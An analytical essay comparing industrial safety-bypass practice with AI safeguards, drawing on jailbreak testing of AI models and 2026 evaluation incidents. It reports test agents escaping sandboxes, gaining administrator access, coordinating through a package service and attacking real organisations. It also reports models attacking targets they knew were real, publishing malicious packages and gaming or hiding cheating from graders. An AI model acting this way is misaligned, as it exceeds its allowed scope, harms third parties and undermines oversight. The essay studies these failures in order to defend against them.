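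In a public attack competition, more capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money companies put into them. An outsider's success therefore depends partly on decisions people inside the company have already made.

### Results from 2026

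UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's models in 2026 focused on cyberattacks. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious request in the test, including multi-turn tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the testers had a configuration problem, so they could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

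OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full skill on public hacking tests. By the July launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

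The subject may explain some of this. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases. A biological test of the same model might have taken much longer.

Results look better for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and says it has added protections against these jailbreaks.

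The card's section on jailbreak testing includes no result from UK AISI, whose team broke every earlier system it tried, and by late October UK AISI had announced no such test of Astra on its blog. Astra's safeguards may well be stronger than those of the earlier systems, but there is no public evidence yet that the team has tried to break them.

### What the hours measure

These tests measure how long skilled people with unusual access take to get a first reliable success. UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's written reasoning and the exact wording of its policy when they attacked GPT-5.6, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. For an earlier test of biological safeguards, OpenAI also supplied models with some guardrails removed and switched off selected protections and enforcement. An ordinary attacker sees little more than a refusal and may lose their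 account after a few refusals.

The number of hours needed to break a safeguard means little without a description of the testers. Cunningham and colleagues' testers took roughly 250 times as long to find one high-risk vulnerability as UK AISI's expert took to break the better-defended of its two systems. The systems, testers and definitions of success differed, so the ratio doesn't show which safeguard was stronger.

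Getting a prohibited answer is also only one step toward causing harm. UK AISI cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't assess whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It also expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack. Someone who got an answer about a pathogen would still have to obtain materials and make the procedure work in a laboratory.

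The tests could also make safeguards look stronger than they are, because testers with a fixed schedule may stop long before a determined group of attackers would. Such a group can work for months, and if one member succeeds, everyone else can copy the method.

For all these reasons, the tests can show something about the safeguards but not how often real misuse succeeds. To estimate that, a provider would have to count real attempts, including those its classifiers missed, and find out what people did with the answers.

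UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. A safeguard that an expert can break in seven hours may still provide this delay if the method doesn't spread.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

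In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system of Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refining and petrochemical company, and installed malware now known as TRITON. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports.

The attackers had entered the company's office network by May, through a poorly configured firewall that faced the internet. Around 29 May, they used stolen administrator passwords to reach an engineering workstation in the plant's ordinary control system. From there they could reach the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers and the workstation that engineers used to program them.

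The safety controllers were separate machines, but a network connected them to the control system they were supposed to back up. A single intruder could therefore defeat both systems, just as a jammed valve defeats both when they share it.

The remaining barrier was a physical key switch on the Triconex controller. In its normal position, the switch blocks changes to the controller's logic, and engineers turn it to program mode when they need to make them. According to public accounts of the attack, staff had left the switch in program mode, so the attackers could load their software over the network without touching the key.

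With the key left in that position, the trip would still have shut down the plant if the pressure had risen, so the lapse was not a bypass. An ordinary proof test would have found nothing wrong. The lapse removed only the protection against someone reprogramming the trip, so it made no difference until someone tried.

On 2 June, the attackers accidentally shut down one safety controller, which stopped the refinery. Schneider Electric's engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after a week. The attackers remained in the network for two more months and tested their software repeatedly.

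At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers shut down the refinery. Investigators found that the controllers had gone to their safe state after their redundant processors compared copies of the program and detected a mismatch. Idaho National Laboratory describes the shutdown as the moment the attackers activated the software. But the mismatch looks more like a second mistake than a plan, since the shutdown revealed the attackers' presence and left the plant safe.

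The refinery was shut down for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue. Nobody was hurt, but the security company Dragos believes the way the attackers targeted the controllers could have led to major damage and deaths. The attack was not fully understood until November, about 90 days after the shutdown.

The case study identifies 41 signs of the intrusion that may have been visible before the August shutdown, and rates 14 of them as relatively easy to notice. It estimates that the company could have recognised the attack in less than ten days by following them up. That may be optimistic, because the analysts already knew what they were looking for, while staff at a working refinery see many odd events that turn out to be harmless.

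### Lapses inside, attackers outside

TRITON is only one attack, and there are far more recorded cases of plant staff bypassing trips. But the attack shows that insiders and outsiders are harder to separate than the second claimed difference suggests. Although the attackers came from outside, they got in through a badly configured firewall, gained control because a key was in the wrong position, and had time because of a mistaken diagnosis.

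Lapses inside AI companies can help outsiders in similar ways. The system that UK AISI broke in 10 minutes had a publicly known weakness that its developer had not fixed. The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 left a fix unverified, much as a plant might be restarted after maintenance without a test of the trip, though no attacker is known to have gained access because of it.

The intruders at Petro Rabigh had to get through a firewall, steal passwords and cross several networks before they could reach a safeguard. A hosted model accepts text from any customer, so any customer can try to get around its refusals from the first message. A jailbreak can therefore succeed even if everyone at the company hosting the model has followed every rule.

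The safety controllers compared their redundant processors mainly to catch hardware faults, but the comparison also exposed the altered program and stopped the plant. A jailbroken model, by contrast, may answer as usual. Unless a separate classifier or a later review of the logs catches the exchange, nothing shuts down and the provider has no incident to investigate.

### An opponent who chooses the moment

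Engineers can estimate how often the pipeline will exceed its safe pressure by multiplying the rate of demands on its trip by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD). This works because the pressure doesn't rise in response to a broken trip. An intruder who controls both the trip and the pressure control system can disable the trip first and then raise the pressure. The estimate is then invalid, even if it was based on many years of good data.

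OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how quickly a measured failure rate can become outdated. The company used more than 700,000 processor hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best attack, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs.

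The 0% applies only to that attack, and UK AISI's testers found working jailbreaks of their own in every round.

A fixed test set can mislead for the same reason. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family, refused 59.0%. Attack programs had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to score low. Half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the improvement more credible. But the test is still weak evidence of how well Astra will resist attacks designed against it.

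OpenAI also reran old jailbreaks against Astra, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new ones. Rerunning old jailbreaks is something like repeating a proof test at a plant. The old attacks and their variations produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but the search for new ones found jailbreaks. A provider that only repeated its old tests would have missed them.

A safeguard can also become weaker even if nobody changes it. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools could reduce a day of expert work to an hour of computing, so a result from last year may overstate how well the same safeguard works now.

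Plants can schedule their proof tests in advance, but a provider also needs to retest when somebody publishes a better attack.

### Security engineering as a guide

Accident investigators usually study failures that nobody intended, whereas security engineers assume that someone is trying to break in. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that safety training for language models has fallen into the same arms race as much of computer security. Attackers find a method, developers block it, and similar methods keep working.

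Williams-King and colleagues attribute this to the difference in effort between attack and defence. New attacks on language models take so little effort that bloggers maintain lists of them, while defences take substantial work and often fail against attacks they weren't built for. From September 2022 to July 2024, anyone could override the standing instructions on OpenAI's leading models by copying one simple sentence. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders have to change this balance of effort, usually by investing heavily in new kinds of defence before the attacks arrive.

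UK AISI's later results support the point about investment but also suggest that the balance can shift within the existing approach. The system that took over seven hours to break still relied on language models with added layers of protection. Its developer had made attacks take much more effort, though it hadn't stopped them.

Computer security also offers lessons about design. Programs in older languages such as C can let a user's data overwrite memory that the program needs for itself. According to Williams-King and colleagues, such memory errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of attempts to contain them. The lasting solutions are to prove the code correct or to write it in a language that rules these errors out. Process engineers similarly prefer a stronger pipe to another trip.

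Language models have a similar weakness, since the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model as one stream with no strict boundary. But nobody has found an equivalent of the safer programming language. The model has to interpret the user's words to be useful, and those words can always include an attempt to persuade it.

Williams-King and colleagues also recommend formal methods where failure would be catastrophic. These methods use mathematical proof to guarantee how a system behaves. As an example of what careful engineering can achieve, they cite a NASA program with 400,000 lines of code. NASA spends about $30 million a year on it, and it has about 4 errors, or 0.01 per thousand lines. At the usual rate of 15 to 50 per thousand lines, it would have 6,000 to 20,000.

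A formal proof requires an exact statement of what the system must do. Engineers can write one for a trip that closes a valve at 95 bar, but no one has done so for a model that must never give useful help with a nerve agent, because "useful" depends on what the reader already knows and what else they can find. Formal methods are therefore better suited to the software around a model, such as the code that decides which commands reach a machine, than to refusals.

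Repairs to AI refusals are also harder to trust than repairs to conventional software. A programmer who corrects a memory error can often show that it is gone, but training a model against one jailbreak only makes certain inputs less likely to work.

Despite these limits, security engineering is the better guide to jailbreaks, because security engineers treat every defence as temporary and plan for the next attack. For example, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have looked together at how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. In ordinary software, this practice lets people who find a flaw report it to the developer before criminals use it.

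Accident history is more useful for understanding how openings like those at Petro Rabigh come about. People can leave a key in program mode for the same reasons they leave a jumper wire in a cabinet. They expect to need it again, and nothing has gone wrong so far. A provider can hire attackers to find a jailbreak, but it has to examine its own priorities and procedures to learn why a publicly known one still works.

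## Safeguards switched off by the people who run the system

The operator of a system can switch off a safeguard that an attacker would have to get past. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models they were testing without some of the usual safeguards had gone after real targets on the internet. These are the closest AI cases so far to an industrial bypass, although the testers had a different motive from most plant operators.

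### A heater that fell five degrees short

On the night of 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators had bypassed a safeguard on the vessel, as some had done at earlier start-ups.

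The vessel destroyed leftover methomyl, a chemical used to make an insecticide. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. To control that heat, operators had to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, heat the solvent to about 135 °C, and only then feed in the methomyl waste. At that temperature, the methomyl broke down soon after it entered the vessel. In a cold vessel, it would build up, and a large amount could then break down at once.

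An interlock blocks an action until conditions are safe. One interlock kept the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, and another kept it closed until the liquid was circulating. Both were part of the ordinary control system. A 2005 hazard review had found that the process had no separate safety instrumented system.

The heater could warm the solvent only to about 130 °C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock once they were within five or ten degrees of the target, opened the valve by hand, and let the heat from the methomyl raise the temperature the rest of the way. This worked, and they got used to it. The bypass required a password, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that caused trouble during start-up.

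In August 2008, the plant was restarting the unit with a new vessel and a new control system. This time nobody had put solvent in the vessel or heated it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty vessel. Because of faults elsewhere in the unit, the waste contained up to 40% methomyl, almost twice the normal level.

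The night shift didn't tell the day shift that the feed had started. When the temperature began to climb that evening, the heat was coming from the methomyl. The heater's steam valve was closed, but the operator at the controls thought the heater was working. The vessel burst at 10:33 p.m. The two men who died had gone to find out why the pressure was rising. Local authorities told about 40,000 people to stay indoors.

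The operators who started bypassing the interlock needed its limit to be only a few degrees lower, but a bypass removes the limit. Their method had been safe because the vessel already held hot solvent, and with the interlock off, nothing checked that the solvent was still there and still hot.

Production was part of the motive. Staff told the investigators that management had set no deadline, but stocks of the insecticide methomyl were running down while demand was rising. The board's press release, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), blamed the premature start-up on pressure to resume production. It called the overridden interlock a principal cause and said that operators had bypassed it before "with managers' knowledge". The full report says only that management did not strictly enforce its own policy.

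The accident required other failures besides the bypass. The board thought proper handovers between shifts would most likely have prevented it. But the 2005 hazard review had judged the risk acceptable on the assumption that the interlocks would be on. The board therefore recommended that Bayer's future reviews examine what happens when someone bypasses a safeguard on purpose.

### What OpenAI switched off

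In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model has to find a flaw in a program and write a working exploit. The models ran as agents with tools for executing commands.

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, because it could not measure the model's skill from blocked answers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents also ran without the standing instructions that customers' versions receive and without auto-review, a feature in which another model checks risky actions before they take effect. The main protection left was a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct access to the internet.

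The sandbox had access to an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave notes for one another, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the package service and it failed late on 4 July.

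This time the responders discovered the administrator access. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI attributes their escape that week to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find answers to their test tasks. They ran commands on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

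OpenAI does not explain the decision of 27 June in its account. Perhaps an alert about hacking was easy to discount during a hacking test. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance in early July, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. Similarly, at Bayer, laboratory results had already shown too much methomyl, but the people running the vessel had not read them.

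### Would the usual safeguards have helped?

OpenAI says its production safeguards would have made a large difference. Its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software used for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reduce the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task to less than 1% of the original level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The company also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

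The company ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. A warning also doesn't stop a run by itself. On 27 June, people received an alert, investigated it correctly and let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed the default and now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This change addresses the decision to let the run continue more directly than a better detector would.

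The test required OpenAI to leave the blocking classifiers off, but OpenAI could still have monitored the models closely, because monitoring doesn't require blocking answers. Its monitoring of reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs.

### A false statement in Anthropic's prompt

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, which the company groups into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

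The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text on another machine. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring, but the models still had their safety training.

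The three incidents involved different models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

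- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used.

- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

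The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic says the results are consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different exercises and saw different evidence. Mythos 5 saw automated scanners install its package and took them for part of the simulation, whereas the research model found that its target's cloud account had nothing to do with the exercise. Even the research model had already broken in when it stopped.

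The six runs are about one in 23,500, but this figure does not measure how often the models' safety training fails. A model could do real damage only if its exercise led it to a real target, and the review does not establish how often that happened.

The exercises also show how staff can weaken a trained safeguard without changing the model's weights. Breaking into a computer is a crime unless it is part of an exercise, so the right response depends on whether the model believes it is in one. Anthropic deliberately removed the classifiers and then mistakenly gave the model a false reason to think an attack was harmless. This is like taking one of the pipeline's two trips out of service for a test while a wrongly calibrated transmitter feeds the other.

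Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the runs in which the model believed the false statement, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic says its production safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but it reports no test of this. By 30 July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

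### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had run a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models, and found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

According to Scientific American, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they did not break out of their sandboxes. The institute had also disabled the filters against cyber misuse. In *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, Lagonsin (2026) describes these conditions as deliberately permissive.

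In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. Other actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and no harm is known to have resulted.

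UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July. The agents failed partly because of a volunteer's caution rather than anything in the test. In Anthropic's case, too, the public registry's own security system removed the malicious package.

About 8% of the institute's runs involved unsanctioned action, a far higher share than in Anthropic's review. The institute's agents all had working internet access, while most of Anthropic's probably ran in properly closed environments, so the gap is weak evidence about the models. Mythos 5's share of the actions is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 122 runs used it.

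### Testing and production pressure

Bayer's operators bypassed the interlock to get production going. The AI testers switched off safeguards to find out what their models could do, which developers need to know before deciding how much protection a model requires. The testers' motive was closer to that of a technician who disables a trip for maintenance.

But a technician usually tests the trip with a false pressure signal while the real pressure stays normal. The AI testers removed the safeguard and created the real hazard, which is more like raising the wells to full pressure to see what happens. An engineer would do that only at a test site where a burst pipe could hurt nobody, and the sandbox was supposed to provide the same protection.

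The testers also had permission, whereas Bayer's operators were bypassing a password. Permission did little to make the tests safer, because the people who gave it were wrong about the remaining protection. OpenAI overestimated its sandbox, and Anthropic believed its partner's machines were offline. Bayer's hazard reviewers had made a similar mistake when they assumed the interlocks would be on. Measures meant to compensate for a disabled safeguard therefore need to be checked before anyone relies on them.

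OpenAI's report gives little evidence that production pressure led the company to let the run continue on 27 June or to resume on 7 July. A long pause in testing could delay a product, since the company tests models before release, but the report mentions no deadline and the research model was never meant for customers. There is better evidence of a milder pressure towards convenience. OpenAI says that its network controls balanced security against usefulness, and many research tasks shared one set of credentials for the package service. The agents used those credentials to build their message board, and later to obtain administrator rights.

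Ordinary users of coding agents have a motive more like that of Bayer's operators. An agent may ask for approval before it deletes files or changes a system setting, and each request interrupts the work. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless actions may start to see the prompts as an obstacle, much as the operators saw an interlock whose condition their heater could never meet. We can't tell from the three incidents how often users turn the prompts off, because all three happened in tests run by specialists.

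Auto-review either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. If this produces fewer pointless prompts, users have less reason to disable them. Bayer could similarly have reduced the temptation to disable its safeguards by fitting a stronger heater. But OpenAI only recommends auto-review to its customers, so someone in a hurry may still work without it.

### When the system looks for a way out

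OpenAI's agents searched for a way out of their sandbox because getting out would help them finish their tasks. None of the four claimed differences between trips and AI safeguards covers this behavior. The methomyl at Bayer did nothing to get the interlock bypassed, and the gas in a pipeline doesn't search for a valve that has failed to close.

Most of the search concerned tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and join in.

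In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. The training software checked only the result, so it rewarded the agent. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

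That model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI believes this training probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board. Bypassing a safety trip doesn't change the gas in a plant, but a model that trains while a safeguard is bypassed can learn to use the opening.

The search extended beyond hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open some links because it had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package service. Agents also tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them, for example by tampering with their own outputs. OpenAI saw no case where this altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, and little sign that agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

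There are good reasons not to generalise too far from these cases. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Some agents had far more room to reason than OpenAI's products allow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, played a smaller part than the research model. In the other two cases, a route to the internet was already open, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

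Models from more than one company tend to look for shortcuts. On 21 July, four days before its own incident began, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April, it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute and one of its human operators. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

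With an agent of this kind, removing one AI safeguard can increase the demands on those that remain. By contrast, if a plant bypasses one of the pipeline's two trips, the other faces no more demands than before, because the pressure still reaches the limit about once in ten years.

Suppose that one run in 10,000 tries to break out when the model has its production instructions, and one in 100 without them. This hundredfold difference is about what OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest. Suppose also that the sandbox stops 99 of every 100 attempts. The chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is then:

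- with the instructions: 1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.01)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%
- without them: 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The sandbox is equally strong in both cases, but an escape is about 95 times as likely in the second. A tester who counted only the safeguards still in place would miss this difference.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, which was not true at OpenAI. Agents posted credentials and methods on the message board, so one agent's discovery helped the others. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material left by earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access. UK AISI's agents also left accounts and materials that later agents could have reused. Testers therefore have to clean the environment between runs as well as repair it.

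Repairs are also less reliable when agents keep looking for a way out. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The blocked routes stayed closed, but the agents found another within two days.

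## Which industrial bypass rules carry over

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had good reasons to run tests with safeguards off. Plants often have good reasons to bypass a trip too, and IEC 61511 sets conditions under which they may keep running while they do. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the relevant clauses from the standard's second edition. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses, so his argument for replacing key switches with software warrants some caution.

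The rules assume that someone controls the safeguard and wants it to work. A provider controls its classifiers and has some control over the refusals of a model it hosts, but it has no control over weights that other people have downloaded.

### Keeping the safeguard separate

Separating the safety system from the ordinary controls protects a plant from a single fault that both creates an emergency and disables the defence against it. Under IEC 61511, nothing that communicates with the safety system may impair a safety function. The standard also requires that operators cannot change the trip's program from their own screens, and bars them from using the engineering tools as their everyday interface.

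The AI equivalent is a classifier whose settings neither the model nor the product team can change. This matters most for agents, because a model that can run commands might otherwise change its own safeguards. The rule works well for classifiers, although a classifier and a model with similar training may still fail on the same requests. It can't work for refusals, because the same weights produce refusals and the rest of the model's behavior. Someone who runs downloaded weights can choose whether to add a separate classifier.

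The switch that turns a safeguard off needs protection too. Elliott argues that software for bypassing a SIL 3 trip should meet the same standard of rigour as the trip, since an error in that software could disable the trip. By the same reasoning, if any engineer can turn off a classifier by editing a settings file, the classifier is only as secure as that file.

### Permission and compensating measures

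Before a plant keeps running with a safety device bypassed, a hazard analysis has to show that compensating measures exist and that they lower the risk enough. On the pipeline, the operator might reduce the flow and post someone with a pressure gauge and a radio at a manual shut-off valve. The rule is meant to keep people from assuming that the rest of the plant will make up for the bypassed device.

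Both conditions matter for AI tests. A reviewer whose analysis only listed isolation as a compensating measure would have approved the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, in which the isolation failed or was missing.

IEC 61511 also tells designers to minimise the need for a bypass while hazards are present. A developer can often do this by letting the classifier score every exchange without blocking any, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. This leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the test still measures its full capability, and the scores can be used to alert someone.

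Fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to a bypass for refusals in hosted models. Before accepting a customer's training job, the provider can assess what the model could do if the training removed its refusals. The provider can also keep separate classifiers running as the compensating measure. For open weights, the developer has to do the whole analysis before release and assume that someone will remove the refusals.

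### Time limits

The standard requires a plant to tell operators the maximum time a bypass may last. According to a note in the standard, the system could enforce this limit and also restrict how many bypasses are active at once. Time limits keep temporary bypasses from becoming permanent, and a cap on their number keeps individually acceptable bypasses from creating too much risk together.

A provider can easily put a time limit on a classifier bypass by making every bypass expire automatically. But hours are a poor measure of exposure for AI, because an evaluation can produce thousands of requests in an afternoon that would normally trigger the classifier. An AI bypass should therefore also have a limit on the number of runs or requests.

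A cap on simultaneous bypasses would have helped at OpenAI. The test required turning off the blocking classifiers, but someone enforcing the cap would have had to ask whether the agents also needed to run without the production instructions and auto-review.

Expiry dates on bypass permits work less well for refusals, because weakened refusals don't recover when the permit runs out. The provider can delete the altered copy of the model on that date or require a new test before anyone keeps using it. The provider can do neither once the weights are on someone else's machine.

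### Showing and recording the status

Under IEC 61511, the status information that operators may need on their screens includes whether a protective function is bypassed. Without that indication, the next shift may rely on a trip that the previous shift disabled. According to Elliott, hardwired key switches leave a poor record for auditors, and engineering tools leave no trace of who applied a bypass or when. He recommends software that shows each new shift the active bypasses and the reasons for them.

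A provider can show the same information for a classifier, including its version, its threshold and any exempted customers. For a refusal, it can record which weights are in use, but no indicator shows whether the model still refuses. The best substitute is a recent test result, which may not hold once the model has new tools. The developer receives no information from downloaded weights.

Someone also has to read the log. OpenAI later found that agents had first written a file to its package service on 20 April, more than two months before the alert of 27 June. The records were good enough to reconstruct what had happened, but responders did not recognise an administrator-level break-in until the service failed in July.

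### Confirming that protection is back

After a repair, a technician may remove the jumper that bypassed a trip but leave the transmitter's isolation valve closed. The screen then shows the trip in service, but the transmitter can't detect the pressure in the pipe. IEC 61511 requires operators to know the steps they must take before removing a bypass, and a functional test afterwards would reveal the closed valve.

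For a classifier, that test means sending known harmful requests by the route customers use. Checking that the classifier is set to "on" isn't enough, as the configuration problem in UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 showed. Someone also has to close any openings the test left behind, such as accounts and credentials that agents created.

If a provider hosts a model and kept the original weights, it can restore the model's refusals exactly by reloading those weights and verifying that every number matches. A valve can't be restored this exactly by repair. If the provider instead retrains the altered model to refuse again, it has to test the result. A developer can't restore refusals in copies that other people hold.

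### Proof tests and changes

A plant proof-tests a trip and also reviews changes to it before making them, because an improvement can introduce new faults. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, has a section on proof testing and a chapter on modification.

Providers can test classifiers and hosted refusals as often as they like, and more easily than a plant can test a valve by closing it, but the results go out of date as attackers and models change. A developer that releases open weights can test its own release, including versions it has deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, but it can't test every version that other people will make.

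A change review for AI has to cover new tools, different system prompts and higher classifier thresholds as well as retraining, because each can alter what gets through. Reviewers also need to consider changes together, since security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, as OpenAI notes. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions of a classifier on the same traffic before the switch. But nobody can reliably predict from the training data how much a model's refusals will weaken, so approval has to wait for tests on the finished model.

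| Rule | Classifier on a hosted model | Refusals of a hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep protection independent | Mostly works, but shared weaknesses remain | Fails, because the weights are shared | Fails for refusals; a separate classifier is optional |
| Analyse hazards and add compensating measures | Works | Works for planned changes; accidental losses need testing | Developer can do this only before release |
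| Limit the duration | Works, if the limit also counts runs or requests | Partly: provider can delete the altered copy | Fails |
| Show and log the status | Works | Partly: shows the version, not whether it refuses | Fails |
| Confirm restoration | Works | Works with the original weights; otherwise needs testing | Fails |
| Proof-test | Partly: tests need new attacks | Partly: tests also need realistic tools and settings | Developer can test only its own versions |
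| Review changes first | Works | Partly: effects appear only after training | Developer can review only its own changes |

The last column describes what a developer can enforce. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can choose to follow most of these rules, for example by adding a classifier and controlling who may switch it off.

### A permit for one evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well a new model can attack software. It plans 1,000 runs and has to stop its cyber classifiers from blocking answers. Under the industrial rules, its permit might read as follows:

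- Work allowed: up to 1,000 runs with one named version of the model. The classifiers keep scoring but don't block. Testers have removed tasks that appear impossible.
- Replacement containment: each run gets its own virtual machine, with no route to the internet or to other runs. Software packages come from a read-only copy inside the machine, and credentials work for one run only. Before the first run, a separate security team tries to break out, with help from a capable model.
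- Live monitoring: another model reads the agent's reasoning and commands as they appear, and a named person is on duty throughout. At the start of each shift, someone stages a fake escape attempt to check that the alert arrives.
- Stop conditions: the evaluation stops automatically if an agent tries to reach an outside address or another run, if a target appears to be real, or if monitoring fails for more than a minute. It also stops if nobody can explain an alert within ten minutes.
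- Expiry: the permit ends after 48 hours or 1,000 runs, whichever comes first. The machines then shut down, and an extension needs a new permit.
- Sign-off: the head of research requests the test, and a head of security with no stake in its schedule approves it. Both must have seen the results of the containment test.
- Restoration: someone outside the test team deletes the machines, turns blocking back on, sends 50 harmful requests by the customers' route and records whether the classifiers blocked them.

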